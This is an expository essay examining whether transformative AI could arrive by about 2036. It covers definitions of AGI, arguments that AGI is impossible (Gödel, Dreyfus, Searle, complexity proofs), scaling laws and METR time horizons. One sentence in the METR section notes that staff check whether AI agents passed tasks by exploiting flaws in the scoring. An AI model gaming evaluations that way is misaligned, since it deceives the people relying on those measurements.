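# Whether transformative AI within a decade could have large and unpredictable effects on society

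## The argument and its terms

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on society is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Some researchers, grant-makers and AI companies think it may arrive within ten years, which now means by about 2036, and that nobody can say with much confidence what it would do. They take this as a reason for governments and other institutions to act, or at least to prepare, before it arrives. The reasoning has five premises:

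1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most cognitive tasks, is possible, or something near it is.
2. It could arrive within a decade.
3. Its effects on society would be large.
4. Those effects are hard to predict.
5. Effects that are large, near and hard to predict are a reason for concern now.

"Could" in premise 2 means that the probability is too high to ignore. Someone who puts the chance at 15% can accept the premise and still expect that AGI will not arrive in time. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, made the claim in this form when setting priorities for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He thought the probability of transformative AI within 20 years was at least 10%, and he was highly confident that a thorough investigation would put it at 1% or more. He used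 the 10% as a figure to act on, though he wrote that there was no solid basis for estimating the probability.

This style of argument could seem to work for anything, since nobody can prove that a strange event has a very low probability. Karnofsky answered that his inquiries could have lowered his estimate but did not. He would have gone lower if his technical advisers had found a longer and more varied list of unsolved problems in AI, or if surveyed experts had put the date for a 10% probability much further off. He also gave meat grown from stem cells a 5% or lower chance of competing with ordinary meat within 20 years, so he did not assign 10% to every bold idea. The weak point is that his estimate rested largely on private conversations with three early-career researchers who were his friends, and he did not expect it to convince outsiders.

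Open Philanthropy later restated the claim as at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, and called it very contentious. "Within a decade" now also ends in 2036, but the 10% estimate covered two decades, and the first has passed without a transition on that scale. If the 10% had been spread evenly over both, only about 5% would be left for the second. Any higher estimate now has to be based on what AI systems have done since 2016.

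Each premise can fail separately. Premise 1 would be false if some part of human cognition were impossible for any machine, as a few philosophers of mind have argued. Premise 2 would be false if progress met an obstacle that would clearly take decades to overcome. Premise 3 would be false if AGI turned out to be a "normal technology", a phrase from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes that outcome as an impact no larger than that of the internet or the smartphone, at a pace to which societies can adapt. Premise 4 would be weaker if people had a good record of forecasting the social effects of comparable technologies. Premise 5 is about what people should do, and it could fail if nothing useful can be done yet, or if waiting would do less harm than acting too early.

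### Definitions of AGI and transformative AI

Forecasters use different definitions of AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, lists eight in current use. Language models drafted most of the review's text, and its human authors checked it. One definition is the ability to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. A stricter one requires AI to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Another scores AI models on ten domains of ability taken from a psychological theory of human intelligence. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with a severe deficit in long-term memory.

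Genewein and colleagues set a fairly low bar for AGI, the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They add that AI models are already superhuman in many respects, so the first system to reach the median on everything else will be far above it on many tasks. This matters for premise 3, because imagining a larger workforce of ordinary people would be the wrong way to estimate AGI's effects.

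Karnofsky defined transformative AI by its effect: it is AI that sets off a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since this leaves a lot to judgement, he gave a second, more detailed definition, which AI can meet in any of three ways:

- It can carry out all the functions of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
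- It can perform, at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or more than half of the world's wages.
- It is itself the main driver of the transition, for instance as surveillance technology or autonomous weapons.

He preferred the term to AGI because AI might change the world through a few domains, such as designing scientific experiments, while lacking many human abilities.

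An AI system could meet the condition about jobs on the day its developers finished it, before any employer had used it, but the shorter definition requires that society actually change. If premise 2 used the shorter definition, premise 3 would be true by definition. The argument is informative only if it starts from a capability and then gives reasons to expect large effects from it.

People also use "transformative" more loosely, as when they say AI is already transforming banking or office work. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) proposes three grades of change to clarify the term. All three require change that is practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it even with the will, the knowledge and the resources. Narrowly transformative AI would have an extreme effect on one important part of life, as nuclear weapons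 did on war and diplomacy. The middle grade would affect most important aspects of life and society, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. Radically transformative AI would be comparable to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which changed the course of economic growth and human welfare. Karnofsky's "transformative" belongs to the radical grade.

The argument may not need the radical grade, since a change of the middle grade could be enough for premise 5 if it happened within a few years. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out that AI builds on information technology that is already in place, so a change the size of electrification might take much less time than electrification did. Businesses might then struggle to find new uses for labour as quickly as the old ones disappeared.

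### Three kinds of unpredictability

"Hard to predict" in premise 4 covers uncertainty about timing, about size, and about kind or direction.

Timing means when a capability or an effect will arrive. Exponential growth makes timing harder to predict because small errors in the growth rate compound. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute (computing power, adjusted for improvements in algorithms) grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of ten billion in a decade. If the true rate were fivefold, the factor would be about ten million, roughly a thousandth as much.

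Uncertainty about size means not knowing whether AI will turn out more like the smartphone or more like the steam engine. Premises 3 and 4 conflict here, because the effects cannot be certain to be large if their size is entirely unknown. The argument avoids this contradiction if premise 3 is read as saying that large effects are likely enough to plan for, though how large is uncertain.

Predicting the effects also requires knowing their direction, meaning what kind of change would occur and who would benefit. Convergence Analysis, a research group, gives four examples of AI transforming society without advanced AGI: mass unemployment, cheap energy that ends scarcity, a totalitarian state that defeats its rivals and becomes extremely stable, and an engineered virus that kills nearly everyone. Someone who knew exactly when the change would come and how large it would be, but not which of these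 it would be, would still have little idea what to prepare. Karnofsky's definition specifies the size of the change but not its kind, so premise 4 depends mostly on direction and timing.

### Capability, deployment and social change

Much of the apparent disagreement over dates comes from people dating different events. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. A capability exists once any AI system has it, and that first system is probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when people have built the capability into widely used products and workflows. Social transformation begins when the capability measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states at a significant scale.

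AI researchers usually forecast when a capability will exist, while economists usually forecast when the economy will change. So a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 can both be right. That fifteen-year lag would be shorter than the one for electricity. American manufacturing saw sector-wide productivity gains only two to four decades after factories first adopted it. With a similar lag, AGI in 2030 would transform the economy between 2050 and 2070.

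The lag may be shorter for AI, because developers can distribute software almost instantly. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues add that sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment, which dynamos could not do. But fast adoption of a chatbot is weak evidence about how fast firms reorganise around a technology, and reorganisation was the slow part of electrification.

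The decade in premise 2 is therefore the time until the capability exists, and the full effects in premise 3 could come well after 2036. This weakens the "near" in premise 5 for matters such as employment, where governments would have time to watch and adjust. It weakens it much less for dangers that don't depend on wide deployment. A system that is very good at breaking into computer networks, or at helping somebody make a pathogen, can do serious harm while few people have access to it, and it need not be AGI by any of the eight definitions. In wargames held in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

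### History of the idea

The idea that technical progress is heading for some kind of break is older than computers. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces it to the American historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the doubling of coal output and concluded in 1909 that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

The usual starting point is a conversation that Stanislaw Ulam recalled in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his 1958 obituary of his colleague, the mathematician John von Neumann. They had talked about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Ulam's sentence is about technology and ways of life in general, and he does not make clear which of them put it that way. Later writers nevertheless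 quote it as von Neumann's prediction about AI.

The statistician I. J. Good (1965) proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same in turn. Good called the result an intelligence explosion.

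At a NASA symposium in 1993, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge presented *The Coming Technological Singularity*, in which he forecast that people would have the technology to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. It had not ended by 2023. Vinge also held that people cannot foresee what minds smarter than their own will do.

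Karnofsky's 2016 version of the argument is much more modest than Vinge's. It gives a probability and a comparison with two historical events, without predicting an explosion or calling the change inevitable. Genewein and colleagues have since questioned whether there would be a single break. They suggest that if AI keeps improving past the human level, society might face a series of transformations as one field of science after another speeds up.

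### Transformationalists and sceptics

Fisher and Severini, who work on government at Georgetown University, divide the debate into two camps. Transformationalists think that AI development could soon reach AGI and so change society profoundly, while sceptics doubt this. Transformationalists disagree among themselves about whether the change would be good or bad. Each camp has a strong and a weak form.

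Strong transformationalists, such as Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, regard the change as inevitable. Kurzweil, the best known of them, accepts that any single technology improves along an S-curve and then levels off. But he argues that each new technology takes over from the last, so overall progress stays exponential and leads to a merger of human and machine intelligence in the mid-2040s. Weak transformationalists, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, think the change is likely if present trends continue and superintelligence is feasible.

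Weak sceptics are also willing to forecast over long periods, but they fit different curves. Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, argues that anything subject to competition eventually levels off. The level is hard to predict, however. In 2005 Modis expected internet use to stabilise at around 72%, and in the United States it is now about 92%. Some strong sceptics think long-range forecasts of technology are not worth making. Others, including philosophers such as John Searle, think intelligence cannot exist outside biology. Fisher and Severini also count the economist Daron Acemoglu as a strong sceptic because he refused to estimate AI's effects more than ten years ahead.

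They argue that the camps divide over three questions that technical knowledge of AI cannot settle: whether non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, how far ahead it makes sense to predict, and whether innovations will outpace bottlenecks. They conclude that transformationalists have a lot to prove, since they need favourable answers to all three, and that the strong form of transformationalism ends up relying on something like faith.

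This is a fair criticism of Kurzweil, but it has less force against the five premises, which are a weak transformationalist argument. A 10% or 20% chance within ten years does not require exponential progress to continue indefinitely. Acemoglu's ten-year limit matches the period at issue, so his work is better read as a rival answer on premise 3 than as a refusal to address the question. The three questions are also more open to evidence than Fisher and Severini suggest. They themselves cite a measurement that favours the sceptics, an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years.

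They also warn, more convincingly, that companies and states that believe AGI is inevitable have a strong incentive to build it first, and that this race brings it closer. The probability in premise 2 therefore depends partly on how many powerful people already accept that premise.

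## Whether artificial general intelligence is possible

The usual case for the possibility of AGI starts from the human brain:

1. Human brains produce general intelligence.
2. Brains are physical systems, and nothing non-physical adds to what they do.
3. A computer with enough time and memory could simulate any physical system closely enough to reproduce its abilities.
4. So a computer could do what a brain does, if it received the same inputs and had some way to act on its outputs.

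The four statements do not require the brain itself to be a computer, because computers can simulate things that do not compute, such as planets in orbit. *Author's Reply to Corey Maley*, a defence of the 2025 book *The Idealized Mind*, accepts computational models as a way to study the brain but rejects the claim that neural systems literally compute, a position compatible with all four statements.

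Critics reject different parts of the argument that artificial general intelligence is possible. Dualists think the mind is partly non-physical. The physicist Roger Penrose accepts that it is physical but thinks brains use processes that no computer can simulate. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith think nobody can model the brain mathematically well enough to simulate it on a computer. Hubert Dreyfus doubted that programmers could turn human skill into rules, or that a machine without a human-like body could acquire it. John Searle accepted that a computer might behave exactly like a person and denied only that it would understand anything.

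Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) raise another objection in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They grant that cognition is computation but argue that nobody could find the right program by learning from data in a feasible time. They quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor: "Flying pigs are also possible in principle." The four statements do leave open whether artificial general intelligence is feasible in practice. A computer that could simulate a whole brain in detail might be far larger than anything people will ever build, and engineers would still need to know what to simulate.

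Evolution gives some reason to think that artificial general intelligence is possible, since it produced brains without a designer. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, uses this against claims that human-level language is intractable, meaning that the resources needed to produce it grow so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic amount would be enough. If producing creatures with human-level language were intractable, then either an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth or P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP, but Guerzhoy finds it easier to believe than the unlikely event.

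His argument from evolution has a weakness, which he mentions. People could only find themselves on a planet where intelligence had evolved, however unlikely that was, so its evolution here is poor evidence that it was likely. Evolution also took billions of years across a whole planet, so its success is very little evidence that people will build artificial general intelligence within the next decade.

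### Three senses of "impossible"

AGI could be impossible in principle, impossible with current methods, or just not achievable within a decade. If no computer could ever match skilled humans at most cognitive tasks, premise 1 would be false and the argument would fail in its standard form. A limit on current methods would make the argument fail only if nobody found a better method by 2036. If AGI will not arrive by 2036, whatever the reason, premise 2 is false, even if AGI is certain to arrive in 2100. A proof that AGI is possible in principle would give premise 2 almost no support.

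Many well-known objections to language models concern current methods. Guerzhoy sorted such objections by the limit they imply: that no computer could do the task, that the task would take too long, that a model could not learn it from a feasible amount of data, that a model could not represent it, or that it is not a computational task at all. A surprisingly large number were about learning. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, for example, argues that human-level AI needs a model of how the world works and that language models lack one. Large enough neural networks can represent almost any such model, so the open question is whether they can learn it from text. If they can't, that rules out human-level AI trained on text alone, but not a system that also learns by acting in simulations or the real world.

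In 2021, the linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors coined the phrase "stochastic parrots", which suggests that language models are limited in what they can represent. On this view, the models stitch together common sequences of words, as n-gram models do. An n-gram model predicts each word from a fixed number of preceding words, and it cannot add two arbitrary integers. Guerzhoy thinks the comparison is arguably right for a neural network early in training but becomes less accurate as training time and data increase.

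### The Lucas–Penrose argument

The best-known argument that AGI is impossible in principle uses a theorem of mathematical logic that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent formal system that includes simple arithmetic, a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is unprovable in the system". If the system proved the sentence, it would contradict itself. A consistent system therefore cannot prove the sentence, and since that is what the sentence states, the sentence is true.

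The philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, applied Gödel's incompleteness theorem to machines. A machine has a finite number of types of operation, so someone could write its workings down as a formal system, and whatever the machine produces as true would be a theorem of that system. The machine cannot produce its own Gödel sentence, but a human who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true, so the human mind is not that machine. If engineers added the sentence to the machine's axioms, or gave it a rule for adding infinitely many such sentences, they would have a different machine with a new Gödel sentence.

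The main difficulty is that the reasoning shows only that the sentence is true if the system is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. If a person's mind were such a system, the person could not prove its consistency either. The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this objection with Lucas before the paper came out. Lucas replied that people's inconsistencies are mistakes, which they drop when they notice them. But this shows only that people try to be consistent, and they could still be wrong about whether they have succeeded.

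Paul Benacerraf raised another problem in 1967. A person can construct the Gödel sentence only for a system they understand in detail, and the system that describes a human mind might be too complicated for anyone to understand. In that case, people could still be machines that cannot construct their own Gödel sentence. Lucas answered that other mathematicians and computers could help, but he did not prove that their help would be enough.

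Penrose revived the argument in two books, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* sets out his 1994 version. Suppose a formal system F captures all my reasoning. I know my reasoning is sound, so F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the statement that I am F. I can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But I am F′, and F′ cannot prove that sentence. This is a contradiction, so no formal system captures all my reasoning.

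The philosopher David Chalmers objected to the step "I know that my reasoning is sound", arguing that this assumption itself leads to a contradiction. The computer scientist Drew McDermott pointed to Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, which mathematicians accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the error. Penrose replied that such errors are correctable and that only "unassailable" mathematical beliefs count, a reply McDermott found too vague to help.

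The logician Solomon Feferman agreed with Penrose that a computational model of the mind is extremely implausible, but wrote in *Penrose's Gödelian argument* that the Gödel argument did nothing to strengthen that view for him. He listed technical errors in Penrose's book, though he did not think correcting them would change the case. Krajewski (2020) argues that Gödel's theorems cannot by themselves refute the machine view of the mind, and that Penrose relies on an extra premise he does not state. Gödel himself drew a weaker conclusion than Lucas did. In 1951 he held that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that nobody can ever solve.

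Even if Lucas was right, his argument is compatible with AGI in the sense used here. He was concerned with whether minds and machines are the same, whereas AGI only has to match skilled humans across most cognitive tasks. He accepted that machines might one day outdo humans "in nearly all respects", and called the question they could not answer a rather trivial one.

Penrose's view is a bigger threat, because he inferred that mathematical understanding depends on physics that computers cannot simulate, probably in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. If so, computers might do badly at mathematics in general. The physicist Stanley Klein doubted the biology, since the brain is warm and its proteins are floppy, which makes quantum effects hard to sustain. The AI proofs of 2026, such as OpenAI's on the equations of fluid flow, are more direct evidence. They show that machines can do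 original mathematics without whatever special ability Penrose had in mind, though they don't address the logical claim about Gödel sentences. But a language model sometimes produces falsehoods and contradictions, so it is not a consistent system, and Gödel's theorem does not limit which sentences it can produce.

### Bodies and tacit skill

Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, began criticising AI in the 1960s and set out his case in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). The AI programs of that time worked with explicit facts and rules, but Dreyfus argued that human experts don't. A beginner at driving or chess follows rules, but an expert sees what the situation calls for, and usually cannot explain how. Michael Polanyi had similarly argued that people have tacit knowledge and so know more than they can tell. Writing more rules does not solve the problem, because it takes judgement to know when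 each rule applies, and rules for that judgement would need further rules.

Dreyfus thought that people can tell what is relevant because their bodies, needs and culture give them a sense of what matters. Fodor had a related worry about what AI researchers call the frame problem, the problem of working out which of a huge number of beliefs are relevant to the matter at hand. Solving it exactly is intractable in general. But as Guerzhoy notes, nobody claims that humans always solve it exactly, so a machine might manage with shortcuts as people do.

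Hubert Dreyfus was largely right about the programs he criticised. Researchers spent decades trying to write common sense down as facts and rules, and this did not produce general intelligence. But neural networks learn from examples, without anyone having to state the rules first. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart argued in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988) that a network will generalise as humans do only if it shares human needs and emotions and has a human-like body. Ragnar Fjelland argued similarly in *Why General Artificial Intelligence Will Not Be Realized* (2020) that computers cannot acquire human-like intelligence because they do not grow up, belong to a culture or act in the world.

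Current evidence is against the claim that tacit skill needs a body, at least for skills that people exercise through text. Good programming is a tacit skill, since no textbook's rules can make its reader an expert. Yet Genewein and colleagues give the example of AI translating a codebase of 500,000 lines from one programming language to another in under two weeks. AI may be able to do this because people leave traces of their tacit knowledge in what they write, even when they could not state it as rules. Machines can also reach expert performance differently from humans. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 mostly by searching through enormous numbers of positions.

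Progress in software is weak evidence about physical skills. AI models are also still weaker on tasks that call for judgement. Dreyfus would have predicted roughly this because the models lack bodies, but they may simply need more development. Further training should help distinguish the two explanations, because if the lack of a body is the cause, training without one should leave the weakness mostly in place.

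### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Smith, a philosopher, argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that AGI is mathematically impossible. They describe human intelligence as an ability of a complex system, the brain and nervous system in constant exchange with their surroundings. The parts of such a system and the ways they interact keep changing, and its behaviour depends on context and on its whole history. Mathematicians can model simple systems such as the solar system very accurately, but they have no comparably accurate models of complex ones. Since a computer can only run mathematical models, they conclude that no computer can emulate human intelligence.

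Landgrebe and Smith argue that machine learning does not get around this problem. A learning method needs training data that represent the cases it will later handle, but a complex system keeps producing new kinds of behaviour, so no sample of its past represents its future. Conversation is one of their main examples. What someone says next depends on their intentions, their relationship with the listener and everything the two have said so far, and Landgrebe and Smith conclude that machines will not master conversation.

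The argument is strong against predicting a particular brain. Nobody will be able to calculate what a given person will say next Tuesday. But AGI does not require such predictions, just as a weather simulation can produce realistic storms without predicting the date of a real one. Engineers can also reproduce a function without modelling the natural system that performs it, as aircraft designers did without an accurate model of a bird or a complete theory of turbulence.

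Landgrebe and Smith could reply that intelligence, unlike flight, consists in coping with new situations, so a machine trained on the past will fail where intelligence matters. This is the stronger part of their case, but researchers can test how far a trained system can go beyond its data, and the theory of complex systems does not supply the answer. The results so far fit poorly with their argument. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found in 2025 that judges in five-minute text conversations took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was prompted to adopt a human persona. This does not show mastery of conversation, but it is much more than their argument would have led anyone to expect. A new mathematical proof is also, by definition, absent from the training data.

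### The intractability proof

Van Rooij and colleagues tried to replace this sort of reasoning with a theorem. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data on human behaviour and free use of any machine learning method, present or future. The data are pairs (s, b), where s is a situation and b is something a human might do in it. The pairs come from a probability distribution D. A situation is a string of n bits, so n measures how complicated situations can get. Out of the set B of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of human-like ones in situation s. A program that chose at random would pick a human-like behaviour with probability |B_s|/|B|. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than a fixed limit K, for which

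Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

A must beat chance by a margin ε(n), which can be tiny and can shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed number d. Ingenia needs to succeed only with a probability that meets the same condition. Van Rooij and colleagues call this task AI-by-Learning and consider it far easier than the one real engineers face.

The paper then links it to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone who can draw samples (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit, must decide whether some short, efficient program predicts y from x perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. They are promised that one of the two is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable.

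Suppose Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. Anybody could then solve Perfect-vs-Chance by treating x as the situation and y as the behaviour. They would run Ingenia's method several times, test each resulting program on fresh samples and keep the best one. If it clearly beat a coin toss, they would conclude that a perfect program exists, and otherwise that none does. Since Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution, Ingenia cannot have a fast method. Like most results of this kind, the proof depends on standard unproven assumptions close to P ≠ NP. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is extremely unlikely to resemble a human mind, and that current ones are "decoys".

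Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found that the meaning of D changes in the argument by van Rooij and colleagues. D is the distribution of human behaviour when they introduce the task, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, because Ingenia's method has to work on the data from Perfect-vs-Chance, which have nothing to do with people. They therefore proved that no efficient method can learn every such distribution, and computer scientists have known something close to this since the 1980s. The proof leaves open whether human behaviour is one of the distributions that are too hard to learn.

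Guerzhoy shows how large the gap is by applying the same reasoning to other tasks. The proof would also imply that computers cannot learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, although neural networks learned to do so in 2012. It would even imply that computers cannot learn to tell bright images from dark ones.

The proof also doesn't account for inductive biases, the built-in tendencies of every real learning method to find some patterns more easily than others. Convolutional networks learn to recognise images well because their design suits the structure of natural images. A proof that AGI is intractable would have to account for the possibility that a method's biases suit human behaviour. It would also require a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has.

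One might defend the proof by arguing that human thought is so general that D is nearly arbitrary after all, since people can carry out algorithms, including cryptographic ones whose outputs no learner could predict from examples. Guerzhoy replies that people have little working memory and would carry out such algorithms on paper, and a learner that saw the intermediate steps would have an easier task. If the data left out the steps, learning might be hopeless but also irrelevant, like trying to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key. He does not claim to have shown that AGI is learnable, and he thinks a better proof is conceivable, but at present there is no proof either way.

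The record of AI systems since 2024 cannot refute the theorem, because the theorem describes how difficulty grows with n, and success at a particular level of complexity does not contradict that. For the same reason, the theorem does not identify a level of complexity at which progress would have to stop. Van Rooij and colleagues are also mainly concerned with cognitive science. They object to treating engineered systems as models of the mind, and *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* repeats that objection. They may well be right that careful tests reveal differences between AI models and humans. But Premise 1 is about whether machines can do the work, and a program can write correct code or a valid proof by a process completely unlike a human's.

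### Whether "general intelligence" is well defined

Some critics think it is a mistake to ask whether AGI is possible, because "general intelligence" has no definite meaning. They have a point if "general" means good at every problem. According to the no-free-lunch theorems, no learning method is better than all others on every possible problem, and a method that does well on some has to do worse on others. Humans are not generally intelligent by that standard either. They are good at the kinds of problems that their ancestors and cultures have faced.

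The argument does not need the term "AGI". One can list the tasks that skilled people do at work and ask whether a machine could do each one. People will disagree about which tasks belong on the list, how many count as "most", and how good a "skilled" human is. These disagreements make it hard for forecasters to say when AGI has arrived, but they give no reason to think that any task on the list is impossible for machines. The vagueness is a bigger problem for anyone trying to prove AGI impossible, because a proof needs an exact definition of AGI. Guerzhoy expects that if a human-level language system appears, people will see it work before anyone formally proves that such a system is possible.

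The abilities of AI models in 2026 support the critics in one respect. Models that prove theorems most mathematicians could not prove do worse than an ordinary competent employee on some tasks that require judgement. A single scale of intelligence describes such models badly, and the term "human-level" could mislead people who expect every ability to reach that level at about the same time.

### Searle's Chinese room

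In his 1980 paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle argued that running a program is never enough for understanding. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and the man follows the rules to choose which symbols to pass back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still does not understand a word of Chinese. Searle held that a computer running a program is in the same position, because it also only follows rules for manipulating symbols.

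The most common reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole room understands Chinese even though he does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and do everything in his head, and he would still understand nothing. Philosophers still disagree about this. Searle thought that an artificial machine could have a mind if it had the same causal powers as a brain, but he denied that a program could give it those powers.

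Searle's thought experiment does not count against premise 1, because it assumes that the room's answers are perfect. A machine that designed new drugs or broke into power stations without understanding anything would have the same effects as one that understood. For the same reason, better AI models do not count against Searle. His argument would bear on performance only if a lack of understanding caused failures, for instance in unfamiliar situations. That would be a separate claim, which people could test by looking for such failures.

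### Transformative AI without AGI

Premise 1 allows for "something near" AGI because, as Karnofsky noted, AI might transform society while lacking many human abilities. Genewein and colleagues describe one way this could happen even if AI models gained no important new capabilities. They conservatively estimate that better hardware and more efficient algorithms will cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. Almost anyone could then afford an AI run like the one that recently found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel and drafted patches for them. Genewein and colleagues call this "Cognitive Industrialization", by analogy with the mechanisation of physical work.

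They mention several things that could limit it. Tasks that still need humans would become bottlenecks. More advanced models might need much more computing power, and some work would need the most advanced ones available, such as defending a computer network against attackers who also use AI. They also leave robotics out of their forecasts, so the estimate covers only work that people can do at a computer. With these limits, the effects might be closer to those of the internet than to those of the industrial revolution.

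An argument that artificial general intelligence is impossible would rule out large effects on society only if it covered the abilities on which those effects depend. Machines that always lacked some human ability could still have large effects if they could do scientific research and write software, and AI systems already do part of both.

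## How fast AI capabilities are growing

Premise 2, that AGI could arrive within a decade, depends on how fast AI capabilities are improving and how long they can keep improving. The four main ways developers can make language models more capable are training with more computing power, finding better algorithms, using reinforcement learning, and letting a model do more computation when it answers.

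Training begins with pretraining, in which a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge amount of text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its errors. More computing power allows a larger model or more text, while better algorithms produce an equally good model with less computation. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which multiplies these two gains together, grows tenfold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, cites an estimate that training compute alone has grown three- to fourfold a year. If both figures are right, better algorithms must contribute roughly another threefold.

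In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever led to success. This works best when a computer can check the answer, for example by running tests on code. Since 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer. Longer chains often give better answers, but they take more computation, which makes each use of the model more expensive.

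### Scaling laws

Scaling laws are formulas that relate a model's average error to the resources that went into pretraining. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known one in 2022:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of model parameters and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. L is the average error per token on text the model has not seen. The error on a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. E is the error that would remain for any model, because no model can predict text perfectly. Researchers estimate the constants A, B, α and β by training many smaller models.

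Both exponents were about 0.3, so increasing N tenfold roughly halves the second term, and increasing D tenfold roughly halves the third. Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D, so halving both terms takes about a hundred times as much. Returns diminish, but predictably, which gave companies the confidence to spend large sums on a model before knowing what it could do.

The formula does not predict particular skills. L is an average over all kinds of text, and very little of that text is long multiplication, for example, so a model could go from failing at it to mastering it while L hardly changed. The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning and the computation a model uses when it answers, which have driven much of the recent progress.

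If the resources for pretraining grow by the same factor every year, the formula implies that L should fall more and more slowly, but at OpenAI it has recently fallen faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed the errors of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The average error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast, after February 2026.

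In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a fairly mundane explanation for the steep part of the curve. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company was catching up, and the steep part should soon end. gw treats this as the default hypothesis, without claiming to know that it is right. A few months of data from one company cannot rule it out.

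### METR's time horizon

Average error is hard to relate to useful work. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, uses a measure that is easier to interpret, called the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced this measure.

METR starts with a collection of self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score automatically. It pays skilled professionals to attempt each task as quickly as they can, and defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks, so it used an expert's estimate. AI agents then attempt the tasks, usually six times each, and staff check whether an agent passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

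For each AI model, METR then fits a curve to the results. If p is the probability of success on a task of length t, the curve is

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.

Here α measures how capable the model is, and β measures how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. They are unrelated to the α and β in the scaling law. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β). At p = 80% the left side is about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/β). With β = 0.7, it would be about a quarter of the 50% horizon.

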